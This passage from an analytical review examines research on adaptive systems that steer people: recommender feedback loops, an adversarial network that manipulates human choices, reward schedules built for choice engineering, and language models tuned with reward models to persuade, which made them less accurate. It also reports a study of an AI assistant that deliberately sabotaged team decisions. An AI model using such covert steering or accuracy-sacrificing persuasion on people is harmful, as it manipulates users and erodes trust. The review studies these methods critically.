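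*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) simulated a mild case with two equally good options. The algorithm chose between them at even odds for the first half of the trial, then gave the leading one a 90% chance. The simple average was still too low. Weighting removed the bias, but it made extreme estimates more common than standard confidence intervals allow for. If a reader had a 1% chance of seeing a message and saw it, their response counts 100 times, so one odd answer can distort the result. Weighting can't help when the chance is zero, because there are no responses to weight.

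Hadad and colleagues make their estimates less variable by giving less weight to observations from periods when the algorithm seldom chose the option being evaluated. Their method assumes that people who arrive late in the trial respond in the same way as those who arrive early. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) tests the method without that assumption, in a simulation of 200 people whose responses rise over time, as they could if a system gradually changed its users. Ordinary inverse-probability weighting appeared unbiased, but Hadad and colleagues' method was noticeably biased because it gave extra weight to late, high responses for the better option and to early, low responses for the other.

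Weighting is also less useful for estimating the effects of a long series of messages. If a bandit chose between two headlines at even odds in each of ten rounds, only about one user in 1,024 would see the accurate headline every time. An estimate of what ten accurate headlines do to beliefs would depend on those few people. Randomly assigning users to whole policies avoids this problem, because everyone in a group then provides evidence about that group's policy.

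### A changed user or a better-informed system

Even a well-run experiment can leave it unclear why behaviour changed. Suppose football rises from 10% to 60% of a user's feed over a month, and the user watches more and more of it. The user may have come to like football, or may have liked it all along, with the system only now detecting it. The click record could look the same in both cases.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, faced this problem in an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, the platform tried to reduce late-night use with short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one. The researchers analysed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 from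 a comparison group with the standard recommender.

In the campaign week, users assigned to the boost spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night than the comparison group, and 2.18% more overall. These are intention-to-treat effects, which compare users by assigned group, whether or not they received a reminder. Only 18.5% of users assigned to the boost received one, compared with 2.3% of the comparison group. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher a week after the campaign and 3.6% higher after eight weeks. Overall use stayed 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks, though in three of those weeks the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

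Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the recommender's learning. On their account, the system had been showing some users too little celebrity-related content to discover that they liked it. The campaign made it try some, the users responded, and the system adjusted their feeds accordingly. Several checks support parts of this account:

- The campaign had no detectable effect on users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., so the extra use seems to come from the night-time boost.
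- Time spent on live streams, which the boosted ranking system did not control, did not change. A general increase in enthusiasm for the platform should have raised it.
- The mix of recommended videos remained different for eight weeks after the campaign. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in users' feeds gained the most.

Luo and colleagues also tried to separate the system's behaviour from the users'. The number of videos watched in a category equals the number recommended multiplied by the share of those that users watch. That share rose in almost all categories. If the celebrities had acted as advertising, it should have risen most in categories close to celebrity content, but the rise had no significant relation to how close a category was. They infer that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category.

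That inference is plausible, but users could also watch a larger share because they have become more willing to watch. The treated and comparison groups were responding to different videos, so we can't tell from the share alone whether the videos were better chosen or the users had changed. Luo and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out a stronger attachment to the platform.

A new habit of watching late at night could also explain the change in recommendations. The researchers argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed. But the recommender uses the time of day, so people who start watching at 2 a.m. may get a different mix even if its estimate of their tastes hasn't changed. The sizes of the changes also fit poorly with an explanation based on celebrities. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos among recommendations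 rose by 3.9% of its usual level, and the share of celebrity entertainment by only 0.6%.

Luo and colleagues also expected the largest effects among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system had most to learn about them. The estimated effects were largest for these users, but the differences from users who had received the most are not statistically significant. The experiment provides strong evidence that the campaign raised use, but weaker evidence about why. It did not measure beliefs. It also did not compare an optimised policy with an unoptimised one, because both groups had a recommender that kept learning.

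### Freezing, swapping and resetting the policy

The platform could have tested the explanation directly by freezing the recommender for a random half of the users in each group just before the campaign. Those users would still have received the reminders, but the system would not have learned from their responses. If late-night use had stayed high only among users whose recommender kept learning, that would have been good evidence for Luo and colleagues' account. If it had stayed equally high in both halves, the cause would more likely have been the users themselves.

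A frozen feed goes stale as new videos appear. To avoid this, researchers can let the system add new videos but stop it from updating its profile of each user. This would test only the effect of what the system learns about each user, because it could still learn from everyone else.

A swap gives people with different histories the same policy, or gives each group the other's. Suppose that after a month, people with a learning feed click on 35% of items and people with a random feed click on 20%. Both groups then see the same random items for a test week. If both click on 20%, the learning feed had probably matched tastes people already had. If the first group clicks on 28%, its month with the learning feed accounts for 8 points of the original 15-point gap, and the feed's choice of items accounts for the other 7. The test can miss a change if people are tired of what they saw all month.

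In a variant called a yoked design, one person's responses control the feed and a second person receives the same items in the same order. Only the first person is in a closed loop. The average difference in their beliefs, across many randomly formed pairs, measures the effect of having the feed follow a person's own responses.

A reset deletes the system's record of a user, so the system has to learn their tastes from scratch. Researchers can compare the user's first responses after the reset with those of similar users who never had the optimised feed. They need the first responses because the system will eventually relearn a taste whether the user always had it or acquired it from the feed. A reset does not return the user to their starting point, and removing a feed may not undo the effects of introducing it.

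All these designs are harder to interpret when the groups' systems share training data. If one algorithm recommends a video and it proves popular, the other can learn this from the pooled records without having tried the video. Brennan, Lin and Peng (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias, and found signs of it in a large test on a global recommender. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) defines what such a test should estimate as the difference between giving everyone one algorithm and giving everyone the other. Comparing two groups that share data can give a wrong estimate of that difference.

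The obvious remedy for shared data is to train each algorithm only on its own group's data. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, this reduced the bias but left each algorithm with less data to learn from, so both could perform differently than they would at full scale. The sleep-reminder experiment also shared data between groups. Luo and colleagues argue that any leakage made the comparison group more like the treated group, so their estimates are, if anything, too small. They also think the leakage was limited, because only a tenth of users had the boost.

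### Users who train their feeds

Even when everyone is shown the same items, their clicks may not reveal what they like if they use them to steer what they will see later. Someone may ignore a song they enjoy because they don't want ten more like it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested for this behaviour in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), using a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each person listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions, so the player never adapted to anyone.

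The researchers varied only what they told participants. They told half to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing about the algorithm.

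Participants who had heard about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, against 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. The songs came from the same random pool, and random assignment made the groups' tastes similar on average. An analyst who treated the number of ratings as a direct measure of interest would therefore have wrongly inferred a large difference in interest between the groups. Expecting personal recommendations also added an average of 3.6 likes and dislikes and 3.0 quick skips per person, and reduced the time people spent on each song.

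The participants might have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that participants told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than those told nothing, even though their instructions did not mention likes. Expecting recommendations also increased clicks on other controls, such as pause and rewind, which no instructions mentioned.

If people were trying to improve their recommendations, as Cen and colleagues suggest, information about the algorithm should have affected people more when they expected to get recommendations. The study found no strong evidence of this, which Cen and colleagues call surprising. Some of the response to the information may therefore have been habit or compliance.

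In a survey afterwards, one participant reported giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated to get more punk. Others said they used private browsing or separate accounts to keep some interests out of their recommendations. Cen and colleagues estimated that about 47% of respondents clearly described using such tactics on platforms they used outside the study. They had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

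In a swap or reset experiment, strategic behaviour can look like a change in preferences. People who have used a learning feed for a month may have noticed that it reacts strongly to likes, and so give fewer of them when both groups see the same items. Researchers can reduce this problem by telling participants, truthfully, that their responses in the test week will not affect any later feed. They can also ask about beliefs in a survey whose answers the recommender never receives.

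## Steering repeated choices by controlling rewards

A system can exploit how people learn, much as people who ration their likes to train a feed use what they know about how the system learns. If its designers can predict how someone will respond to each reward or disappointment, they can arrange the rewards so that the person learns to favour a particular option. In the recommender simulations, the users followed rules written by researchers. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, instead fitted a model to real people's choices, trained an algorithm to steer the model, and tested the algorithm on new people.

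### Training an adversary on a model of people

Dezfouli and colleagues used records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions to train a recurrent neural network, which they call the learner model, to predict each person's next choice. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that summarises the sequence so far. At each step, the learner model took in the person's last choice, the reward that followed and what was now on the screen, then gave a probability for each available choice. The researchers kept the network small, with three to ten units depending on the task, to make its predictions less likely to fail in situations the original participants had rarely encountered.

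They then froze the learner model and used reinforcement learning to train a second algorithm, the adversary, against it. The adversary controlled what the learner model saw or won, and earned a reward whenever the learner model behaved as the researchers had specified. An early win can affect choices many trials later, so the adversary had to maximise its total reward over the whole task, like the planning recommenders in the simulations. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with live participants.

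Finally, the adversary set rewards for real people. The learner model now tracked each person's choices and rewards instead of making choices itself. It passed its internal state to the adversary, which used it to set the next rewards. This was a closed loop, but neither network was still learning. The adversary applied a policy it had learned from simulated people.

### Two squares with equal rewards

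In the first task, participants chose between two squares 100 times. A smiley face meant they had won one cent, and a sad face meant they had won nothing. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay, and participants saw the result only for the square they picked. The adversary's objective was to make them pick one square, the target, as often as possible.

It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 trials, so it could not simply put a reward on the target every time and never on the other square. A reward assigned to one square counted towards that square's 25 even if the participant chose the other square and never saw the reward.

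Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 484 people's choices and tested the adversary on 157 others, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These participants chose the target on 70% of trials on average, compared with 76.4% in simulation, so results from simulated people don't fully carry over to real ones. *AI can now learn to manipulate human behaviour*, a popular account from CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, reports that the AI was successful about 70% of the time. That makes the effect sound larger than it was, because people with no preference would choose the target half the time anyway. Compared with that baseline, the adversary added about 20 target choices per 100. The baseline is itself an assumption, because the researchers did not run a comparison group with randomly placed rewards.

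The adversary succeeded mainly by hiding the other square's rewards, assigning them to trials on which the learner model predicted that the person would choose the target. Suppose someone picks the other square on 30% of trials. If its 25 rewards fell at random, this person would find 7.5 on average. If the adversary placed them only on trials where the chance of picking that square was 10%, the average would fall to 2.5. The adversary also placed the target's rewards on trials where the person was likely to find them.

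In simulated runs, the adversary combined these moves. In one run, it rewarded the target continuously at first. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it only some of the time, which saved rewards for later with little effect on choices. It also used up the other square's quota of rewards when the person would not see them. When the person strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. In another run, the simulated person tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward. The adversary therefore put a reward on the other square just after each such try, when the person was about to leave it.

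Early failures with the other square lead to a low estimate of its value and fewer later tries, so there is little evidence to correct the estimate. The same problem occurs in a bandit algorithm's own records. The adversary makes it worse by ensuring that the remaining tries usually fail.

These tactics depend on an accurate model of the learner. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, the algorithm behind the simulated political recommender. That adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the model of human choices chose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on the human model got simulated Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time.

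### Errors and trust

The second task tested whether an adversary could steer people without seeing what they did. Participants had to press the space bar when a common "go" shape appeared, such as an orange circle, and hold back when a rare "no-go" shape appeared, such as a blue triangle. Of the 350 trials, 90% were "go". The adversary tried to cause as many mistakes as possible by changing only the order of the shapes.

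The 139 participants who faced the adversary made an average of 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order. The extra 2.2 errors are a 23% increase, but they affect fewer than one trial in 100. The adversary placed more of the no-go shapes towards the end, when people in the training data were more likely to press by mistake. It still spread them out, probably because people would have been more careful if many had appeared close together. Dezfouli and colleagues had collected the random-order data earlier, to train the learner model, so differences between the two groups of recruits could explain part of the gap. The researchers also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors in either condition, which could hide the adversary's largest effects.

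The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and chooses how many to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor, earning one cent per unit, and the adversary played the trustee. The researchers trained one version of the adversary to maximise its own earnings and another to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. They trained both using a learner model fitted to data from 232 people who had received random repayments.

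The profit-seeking version, tested on 209 people, usually began with generous repayments and then cut them sharply once investors trusted it. If someone invested very little in the early rounds, it returned up to 75% of the tripled sum to encourage larger investments. It repaid nothing in the last round, when there was no future investment to protect. It earned significantly more than the random or fairness-seeking trustee, but that alone does not show how far it changed investors' behaviour. If an investor sends 10 units every round regardless of repayments, a trustee who returns half of the tripled sum keeps 15, and one who returns a quarter keeps 22.5.

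The fairness-seeking version, tested on 155 people, produced a smaller gap in earnings than the other two. If an investor sent 10 units, it returned roughly a third of the resulting 30, which left both players with about 20. When investments were small, no repayment could equalise the round. An investor who sent nothing, for example, kept 20 while the trustee got nothing. In early rounds this version therefore repaid a lot to encourage larger investments, which let it balance the totals later. The version that exploited investors also built trust early on, so the same technique can serve fairness or exploitation, depending on the objective its designers choose.

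### The Choice Engineering Competition

The two-square task came from an academic competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) had announced the year before in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to know whether quantitative models of choice can shape behaviour better than the qualitative principles behind "nudges". In their terms, a choice architect uses qualitative principles. One such principle is that early experiences have a strong influence, so an architect might put all the target option's rewards at the start and all the other option's at the end. A choice engineer uses a model that gives a probability for every choice, and searches for the reward schedule that works best according to that model.

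There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to assign 25 rewards to each option over 100 trials, so the search for the best schedule is large. Dan and Loewenstein used simulated Q-learners to illustrate how much optimising the schedule could help. The learners chose the target 55% of the time under the architect's simple schedule, 64% under a schedule optimised for Q-learning, and 70% under an optimised schedule that responded to each learner's past choices. But when they optimised the two schedules for a different model of choice, the figures fell to 53% and 52%, worse than the simple schedule.

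The competition had two tracks, which the organisers planned to judge separately. In the static track, researchers submitted a fixed sequence of rewards, the same for every participant. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that set each trial's rewards based on the participant's earlier choices and rewards. Both tracks required 25 rewards for each option. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Mechanical Turk, each of whom faced one entry, and assigned more participants to the entries that were doing best.

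*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to *Beyond intuition* (2025), a Hebrew University press release about the results, the best schedule relied on a model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), which combines several behavioural tendencies. It beat schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition. Plonsky, who designed it with Ido Erev, is also an author of the paper reporting its win. The competition's announcement had offered winners the chance to become co-authors.

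### A pattern as carrot and stick

A program based on a qualitative idea got a stronger result in the same competition. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the program, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. The idea came from informal tests of their static schedules. Colleagues who tried these schedules kept remarking that they had worked out the logic, according to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers. The designers guessed that people would stay with an option whose rewards they could predict.

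RaCaS starts by rewarding every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and shortens the interval again towards the end. The pattern pauses if the participant chooses the other option and resumes only after they return to the target. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the program switches to an easier pattern to draw the participant back. It places the other option's rewards on trials when the target is also due a reward, because a participant who has spotted the pattern will probably choose the target then. It places any leftover rewards in the final trials.

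The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time on average. Its designers entered two slightly different versions, which reached 70.4% and 69.2%. Both did better than every other entry in either track. Participants under RaCaS won about 25 rewards each, no more than they could have expected by choosing at random. Those who chose the target 40 to 60% of the time averaged 28 rewards, and the rest averaged 24.6.

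Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake. The experiment is weak evidence for that explanation, because RaCaS also rewarded the target early and hid the other option's rewards. On average, about three-quarters of the rewards that participants found came from the target. The reported averages imply that choosing the target was rewarded roughly 27 times in 100, and choosing the other option about 21. So even a participant who noticed no pattern had reason to prefer the target. A better test would keep the early rewards and the hiding but make the target's rewards irregular. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say that they cannot separate predictability from a feeling of control or a dislike of risk.

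### Whether quantitative models won

The two claims of victory seem to concern different tracks. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say that an earlier preprint by the organisers covers the static track, so the win for quantitative models was probably in that track. RaCaS competed in the dynamic track.

The table also includes the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues developed, which did the same task outside the competition. The figure for the CATIE schedule is calculated from the gaps that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report between RaCaS and the best static entry.

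| Schedule | Design | Responds to the participant's choices | Target choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATIE schedule, static winner | Quantitative | No | About 65% |
| Best static schedule by the RaCaS team | Qualitative | No | About 64% |
| RaCaS | Qualitative | Yes | 69.8% |
| Adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues | Quantitative | Yes | 70% |

Among these four, quantitative and qualitative designs did about equally well, both when they could respond to the participant and when they could not. *Behind RaCaS* notes that the team's own static schedule did not differ significantly from the static winner. The larger difference, about 5 percentage points, is between the schedules that responded to participants and those that did not. The comparison with Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary is loose, because that adversary was tested on different recruits. Still, the results do not show that quantitative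 models generally steer people better than psychological intuition, or the reverse. The quality of the model did matter, since CATIE beat Q-learning.

Models fitted to data did better in a later experiment. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar and colleagues (2025) gave 25 human teams an AI assistant that behaved normally for ten rounds and then tried to damage the team's decisions for 15. The attack used a model from cognitive psychology for some teams and a machine-learning model fitted to data for the others. The researchers compared each team's final score with a projection from its first ten rounds. The machine-learning attack lowered scores significantly and did more damage than the psychological one, whose effect was not statistically significant. The result is tentative because each condition had only 12 or 13 teams and the comparison was with a projection rather than an unattacked group.

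### What moved, and what might not

The two-square experiments show that controlling when rewards arrive can change what people choose, even when the total available from each option stays the same. They do not show a change in beliefs, because nobody asked participants what they believed. Many may have concluded that the target paid better, which would have been true in their own experience, although the schedule gave both squares the same number of rewards. The researchers could have tested this by asking people to estimate how many of each square's 100 outcomes were wins. Some participants may instead have stayed with the target out of habit or curiosity about its pattern, without any view on which square paid more.

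Participants also had little reason to resist. They received 40 cents for taking part and one cent per reward, so the more evenly divided participants under RaCaS and the rest differed in earnings by less than four cents. They had no prior reason to care which square they clicked. Someone choosing a pension or a news source has more at stake, usually has existing preferences, and can often check the options elsewhere.

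The designers also had complete control over the rewards. A video service decides which clips to show, but it can't control how much viewers enjoy them. An app that hands out points or discounts is closer to the experiment, though it doesn't control its competitors' rewards. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast the effect of RaCaS, 1.16 standard deviations, with a meta-analysis that put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. Much of that difference may reflect the setting. Many other things in people's lives influenced the choices studied in the meta-analysis, while participants in the RaCaS experiment only had to choose between two squares.

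The researchers chose a target and rewarded the adversary for reaching it, whereas a recommender that shifts its users' tastes usually does so while pursuing more clicks. The adversary also learned from a model of people and did not update during the test, unlike the bandits that use live responses to select persuasive messages. RaCaS followed rules written by people and did not learn at all. The experiments therefore show how much a system can steer people when it responds to them, but not how much continued learning from their responses would add. Under RaCaS, the preference for the target grew during most of the session, but it is unknown whether that preference would have lasted after a switch to openly equal rewards or a night's sleep.

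### Detecting steering from records of choices

If this kind of steering leaves a distinctive pattern in people's choices, an auditor might be able to find it without access to the algorithm. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), early work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a test based on this idea. The test fits a recurrent network to records of choices. The network has only four internal units, so it is simple enough to inspect. *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2024) had already used small networks to study ordinary human decisions.

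The test uses the network's fixed points. A fixed point is the value at which the network's preference settles if it receives the same event over and over, such as a choice of one square followed by no reward. George and colleagues report that, in a two-option task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices of one option moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to +1.11 under an adversary. If these values are the log odds of choosing that option, the probability rose from about 44% to 75%. People would normally move away from an option that kept going unrewarded, but under the adversary they would stay with it. That would fit the tactic of rewarding the target only some of the time, which accustoms people to unrewarded choices.

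The proposed audit would fit such a network to each user's records, extract this fixed point, and raise a warning if it fell outside the range seen under ordinary rewards. George and colleagues also report that people's baseline fixed points predict their susceptibility to the adversary (correlation −0.60), and that 36% of people resisted it.

The work's two published abstracts give different interpretations of the same shift. According to one, adversaries reshape the entire pattern of fixed points. In the other, they change only specific parts, and the fixed points for rewarded choices did not move significantly in the two-option task. The difference matters to an auditor, who has to know which changes to look for.

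Even a reliable shift would not by itself identify an adversary, because a game that becomes harder or a shop that ends a sale also changes how often people's choices are rewarded. An auditor would need to know how often such ordinary changes trigger the warning. To predict someone's susceptibility before any steering began, the auditor would also need records from a period known to be free of it, and a user whose rewards have come from an optimised system since they signed up has no such period.

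## Learning which messages persuade

The adversary in the two-square task earned a reward whenever someone clicked on the right square. Designers can also reward a system for changing what people say they think, measured before and after a message, or for getting people to take an action the message is meant to prompt, such as donating. Such a system learns about influence directly rather than as a by-product of maximising clicks.

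The idea is older than chat assistants. Around 2010, the Dutch researcher Maurits Kaptein and his colleagues proposed "persuasion profiles", which record how well each person responds to general strategies such as quoting an expert or saying what most other people do. The system tries a strategy and updates the profile according to whether it worked. Two people looking at the same book in an online shop might then see different reasons to buy it.

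### One update of a message-selecting bandit

In a made-up example, a health service wants people to book a flu jab and has two text messages. Message A gives the address and opening hours of the nearest clinic, and message B gives the number of neighbours who have already booked. The service uses Thompson sampling, a bandit method that sends each message with a probability equal to its chance of being the better one, given the results so far.

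At the start, the system treats every booking rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each message, so A has a 1/2 chance of being better. It sends A to someone under 40, who books. High booking rates for A in this age group are now more plausible than low ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability density at each rate r becomes proportional to r, and its mean rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Because B's possible rates are still evenly spread, the chance that A is better is also 2/3, and the next person under 40 gets A with that probability. If that person gets B and doesn't book, the chance that A is better rises to 5/6.

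People over 40 still get each message half the time, because this system keeps a separate tally for each age group. Practical versions fit one statistical model to many characteristics, so results from one kind of person also inform predictions about others. Such a system can also react strongly to luck early on. In this example, a single booking changes the odds from even to two to one.

### An adaptive experiment in Kenya and Nigeria

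Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2024), in *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, used this method to look for messages that discourage people from sharing false claims about COVID-19. They recruited 15,292 people through Facebook adverts. A chatbot on Facebook Messenger showed each person two true and two false posts before the intervention and another four afterwards. For each post, the chatbot asked whether they would share it publicly on their Timeline and whether they would share it privately through Messenger.

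The reward was a score for "sharing discernment":

score = −M + 0.5 × T

M is the number of times the person said yes to sharing a false post after the intervention, and T is the same count for true posts. With two posts of each kind and two questions about each post, the score runs from −4 to 2. False posts count double because the researchers thought sharing a false post does more harm than sharing a true one does good.

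The first stage, with 4,761 people, tested 40 combinations of a message to the user (one of seven, or none) and an addition to false posts (one of four, or none). *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, lists the seven messages: a nudge to think about accuracy, a prompt to deliberate, a prompt to suppress emotion, a pledge, tips from Africa Check, tips from Facebook, and a training video. The additions to false posts included a fact-check label and links to related articles.

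During this stage, the system updated its probabilities after each batch of participants, weighting the data to correct for its own uneven choices. But each person received only one intervention, so the system learned from earlier participants, not from how the same person had reacted to a previous message.

The adaptation barely helped the people in the first stage. Their average score was −0.445, and Offer-Westort and colleagues estimate that it would have been −0.456 with uniform random assignment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suspect that the algorithm initially favoured options that only looked promising. By contrast, *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (2022) reports that using a contextual bandit to choose which charities to propose would substantially improve outcomes during the experiment. However, the targeting rule learned from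 the bandit's data would be only about 1% better than one learned from data collected with uniform random assignment.

In the second stage, Offer-Westort and colleagues stopped the adaptation and tested the most promising options on 10,531 new people. Some received the same intervention regardless of who they were. For others, a targeting rule learned in the first stage used their characteristics to choose one of four messages. Without any intervention, people intended to share false posts 46.6% of the time. The accuracy nudge reduced this by 2.3 percentage points, and the targeting rule by 2.0. The nudge raised the discernment score by 0.066, and the rule raised it by 0.069. The rule did not meaningfully beat the best single message. It could hardly have done so, because it would have given 83.1% of participants the accuracy nudge.

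A simpler rule, which chose only between the nudge and Facebook's tips, did better, reducing intended sharing of false posts by 3.3 points, 1.0 more than giving everyone the nudge. The extra reduction came from the fifth of participants to whom the rule would have sent the tips. They intended to share false posts 55.5% of the time after the nudge but 49.0% after the tips. The researchers think the four-message rule had too many options for the amount of data and so partly fitted noise.

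This second result needs confirmation. The researchers had not registered the analysis in advance, and they never assigned anyone by the simpler rule. They estimated its effect from people who happened to receive the message it would have picked. It is also uncertain which single message is best, since the reanalysis could not rule out that it was the pledge. The study measured whether people said they intended to share posts, so it does not show that anyone stopped believing the false ones.

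A system that sends people messages over weeks could learn from each person's responses. *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes software that can do this for supportive text messages while running alongside it a version that picks messages uniformly at random. Comparing the two would show what the learning adds.

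### Training a language model on attitude change

A bandit can try each of eight messages hundreds of times, but a language model rarely writes the same reply twice, so developers need a way to predict how persuasive a new reply will be. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made these predictions with a reward model, a second model that scores the language model's replies.

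Three studies involved 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers used 56,283 conversations from the first study to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicted the persuasive outcome from the conversation up to any point. In the later studies, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring reply.

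The gain from this selection depends on how much the candidates differ, so there is little to gain if the model writes nearly the same reply every time. If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 20 about 1.9. Suppose the replies' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.5 with the reward model's scores. Choosing the highest-scoring of 12 replies then adds about 0.8 points per turn, and choosing the highest-scoring of 20 adds about 0.9.

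The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, using about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. They finished all the tuning before the tests. The replies depended on what each participant wrote, so each conversation had a feedback loop, but neither model learned from the new participants.

The table shows each gain and the size of the effect without it, using figures from Hackenburg and colleagues' accepted manuscript.

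| Change to the system | Added persuasion (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, with open Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, training after the initial stage raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The reward model produced a pooled gain of about 32% for the Llama models but only 6% for the commercial ones, and it made no difference in one of the two studies with commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies may have varied too little for it to help. But the reward model still raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9,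 roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without the money to train a large model could therefore make a small one persuasive cheaply.

Imitating successful conversations added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. In contrast, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that a model first trained on conspiracy material changed attitudes 73% more after fine-tuning on persuasive examples. The two results do not directly conflict, because the starting points differed. The same study also used preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the preferred reply in each pair, even if that reply persuades no one. The study suggests that this training may not directly increase attitude change.

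Models told to rely on facts and evidence were more persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The gain was about as large as the one the reward model gave Llama, and it required no training. Models told to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing, were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction.

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same later training. Among commercial models, whose developers train them in different and undisclosed ways, size was not reliably related to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. That gain is larger than the reward model's, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's training rewarded anything related to persuasion.

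### What the gains cost in accuracy

The reward model scored replies on predicted attitude change, without regard to accuracy. Selecting the Llama models' replies by these scores reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy more in the most persuasive models. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, against 78% under the other instructions. In the combinations of model, instruction and training that persuaded people most, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

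False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people more. The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy. Each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. A language model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings of a sample correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

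One month after the first study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. That study came before any tuning for persuasion, so it shows only that the effect of an ordinary, instructed model can partly last. The researchers did not measure how long the reward model's additional 2.3 points lasted.

### Tailoring messages to the individual

More data about people helps a system persuade them only if different people respond best to different messages. The gain from tailoring is the average effect when everyone gets the message that works best on them, minus the average effect of the best single message. Suppose message A moves half of the population by 10 points and the other half by 6, and message B does the reverse. Either message alone has an average effect of 8 points, and perfect tailoring has an average effect of 10. Tailoring would add nothing if A worked better on everyone.

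Experiments with language models differ in how much they find that tailoring a message makes it more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages ChatGPT tailored to psychological traits, such as personality and moral values, were effective in marketing, politics and health. Its seven sub-studies measured attitudes and intentions.

The best-known evidence that tailored messages persuade better is weaker than it first appeared. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a topic for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts but did not tune it for the task, and it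 did not learn from one debate to the next.

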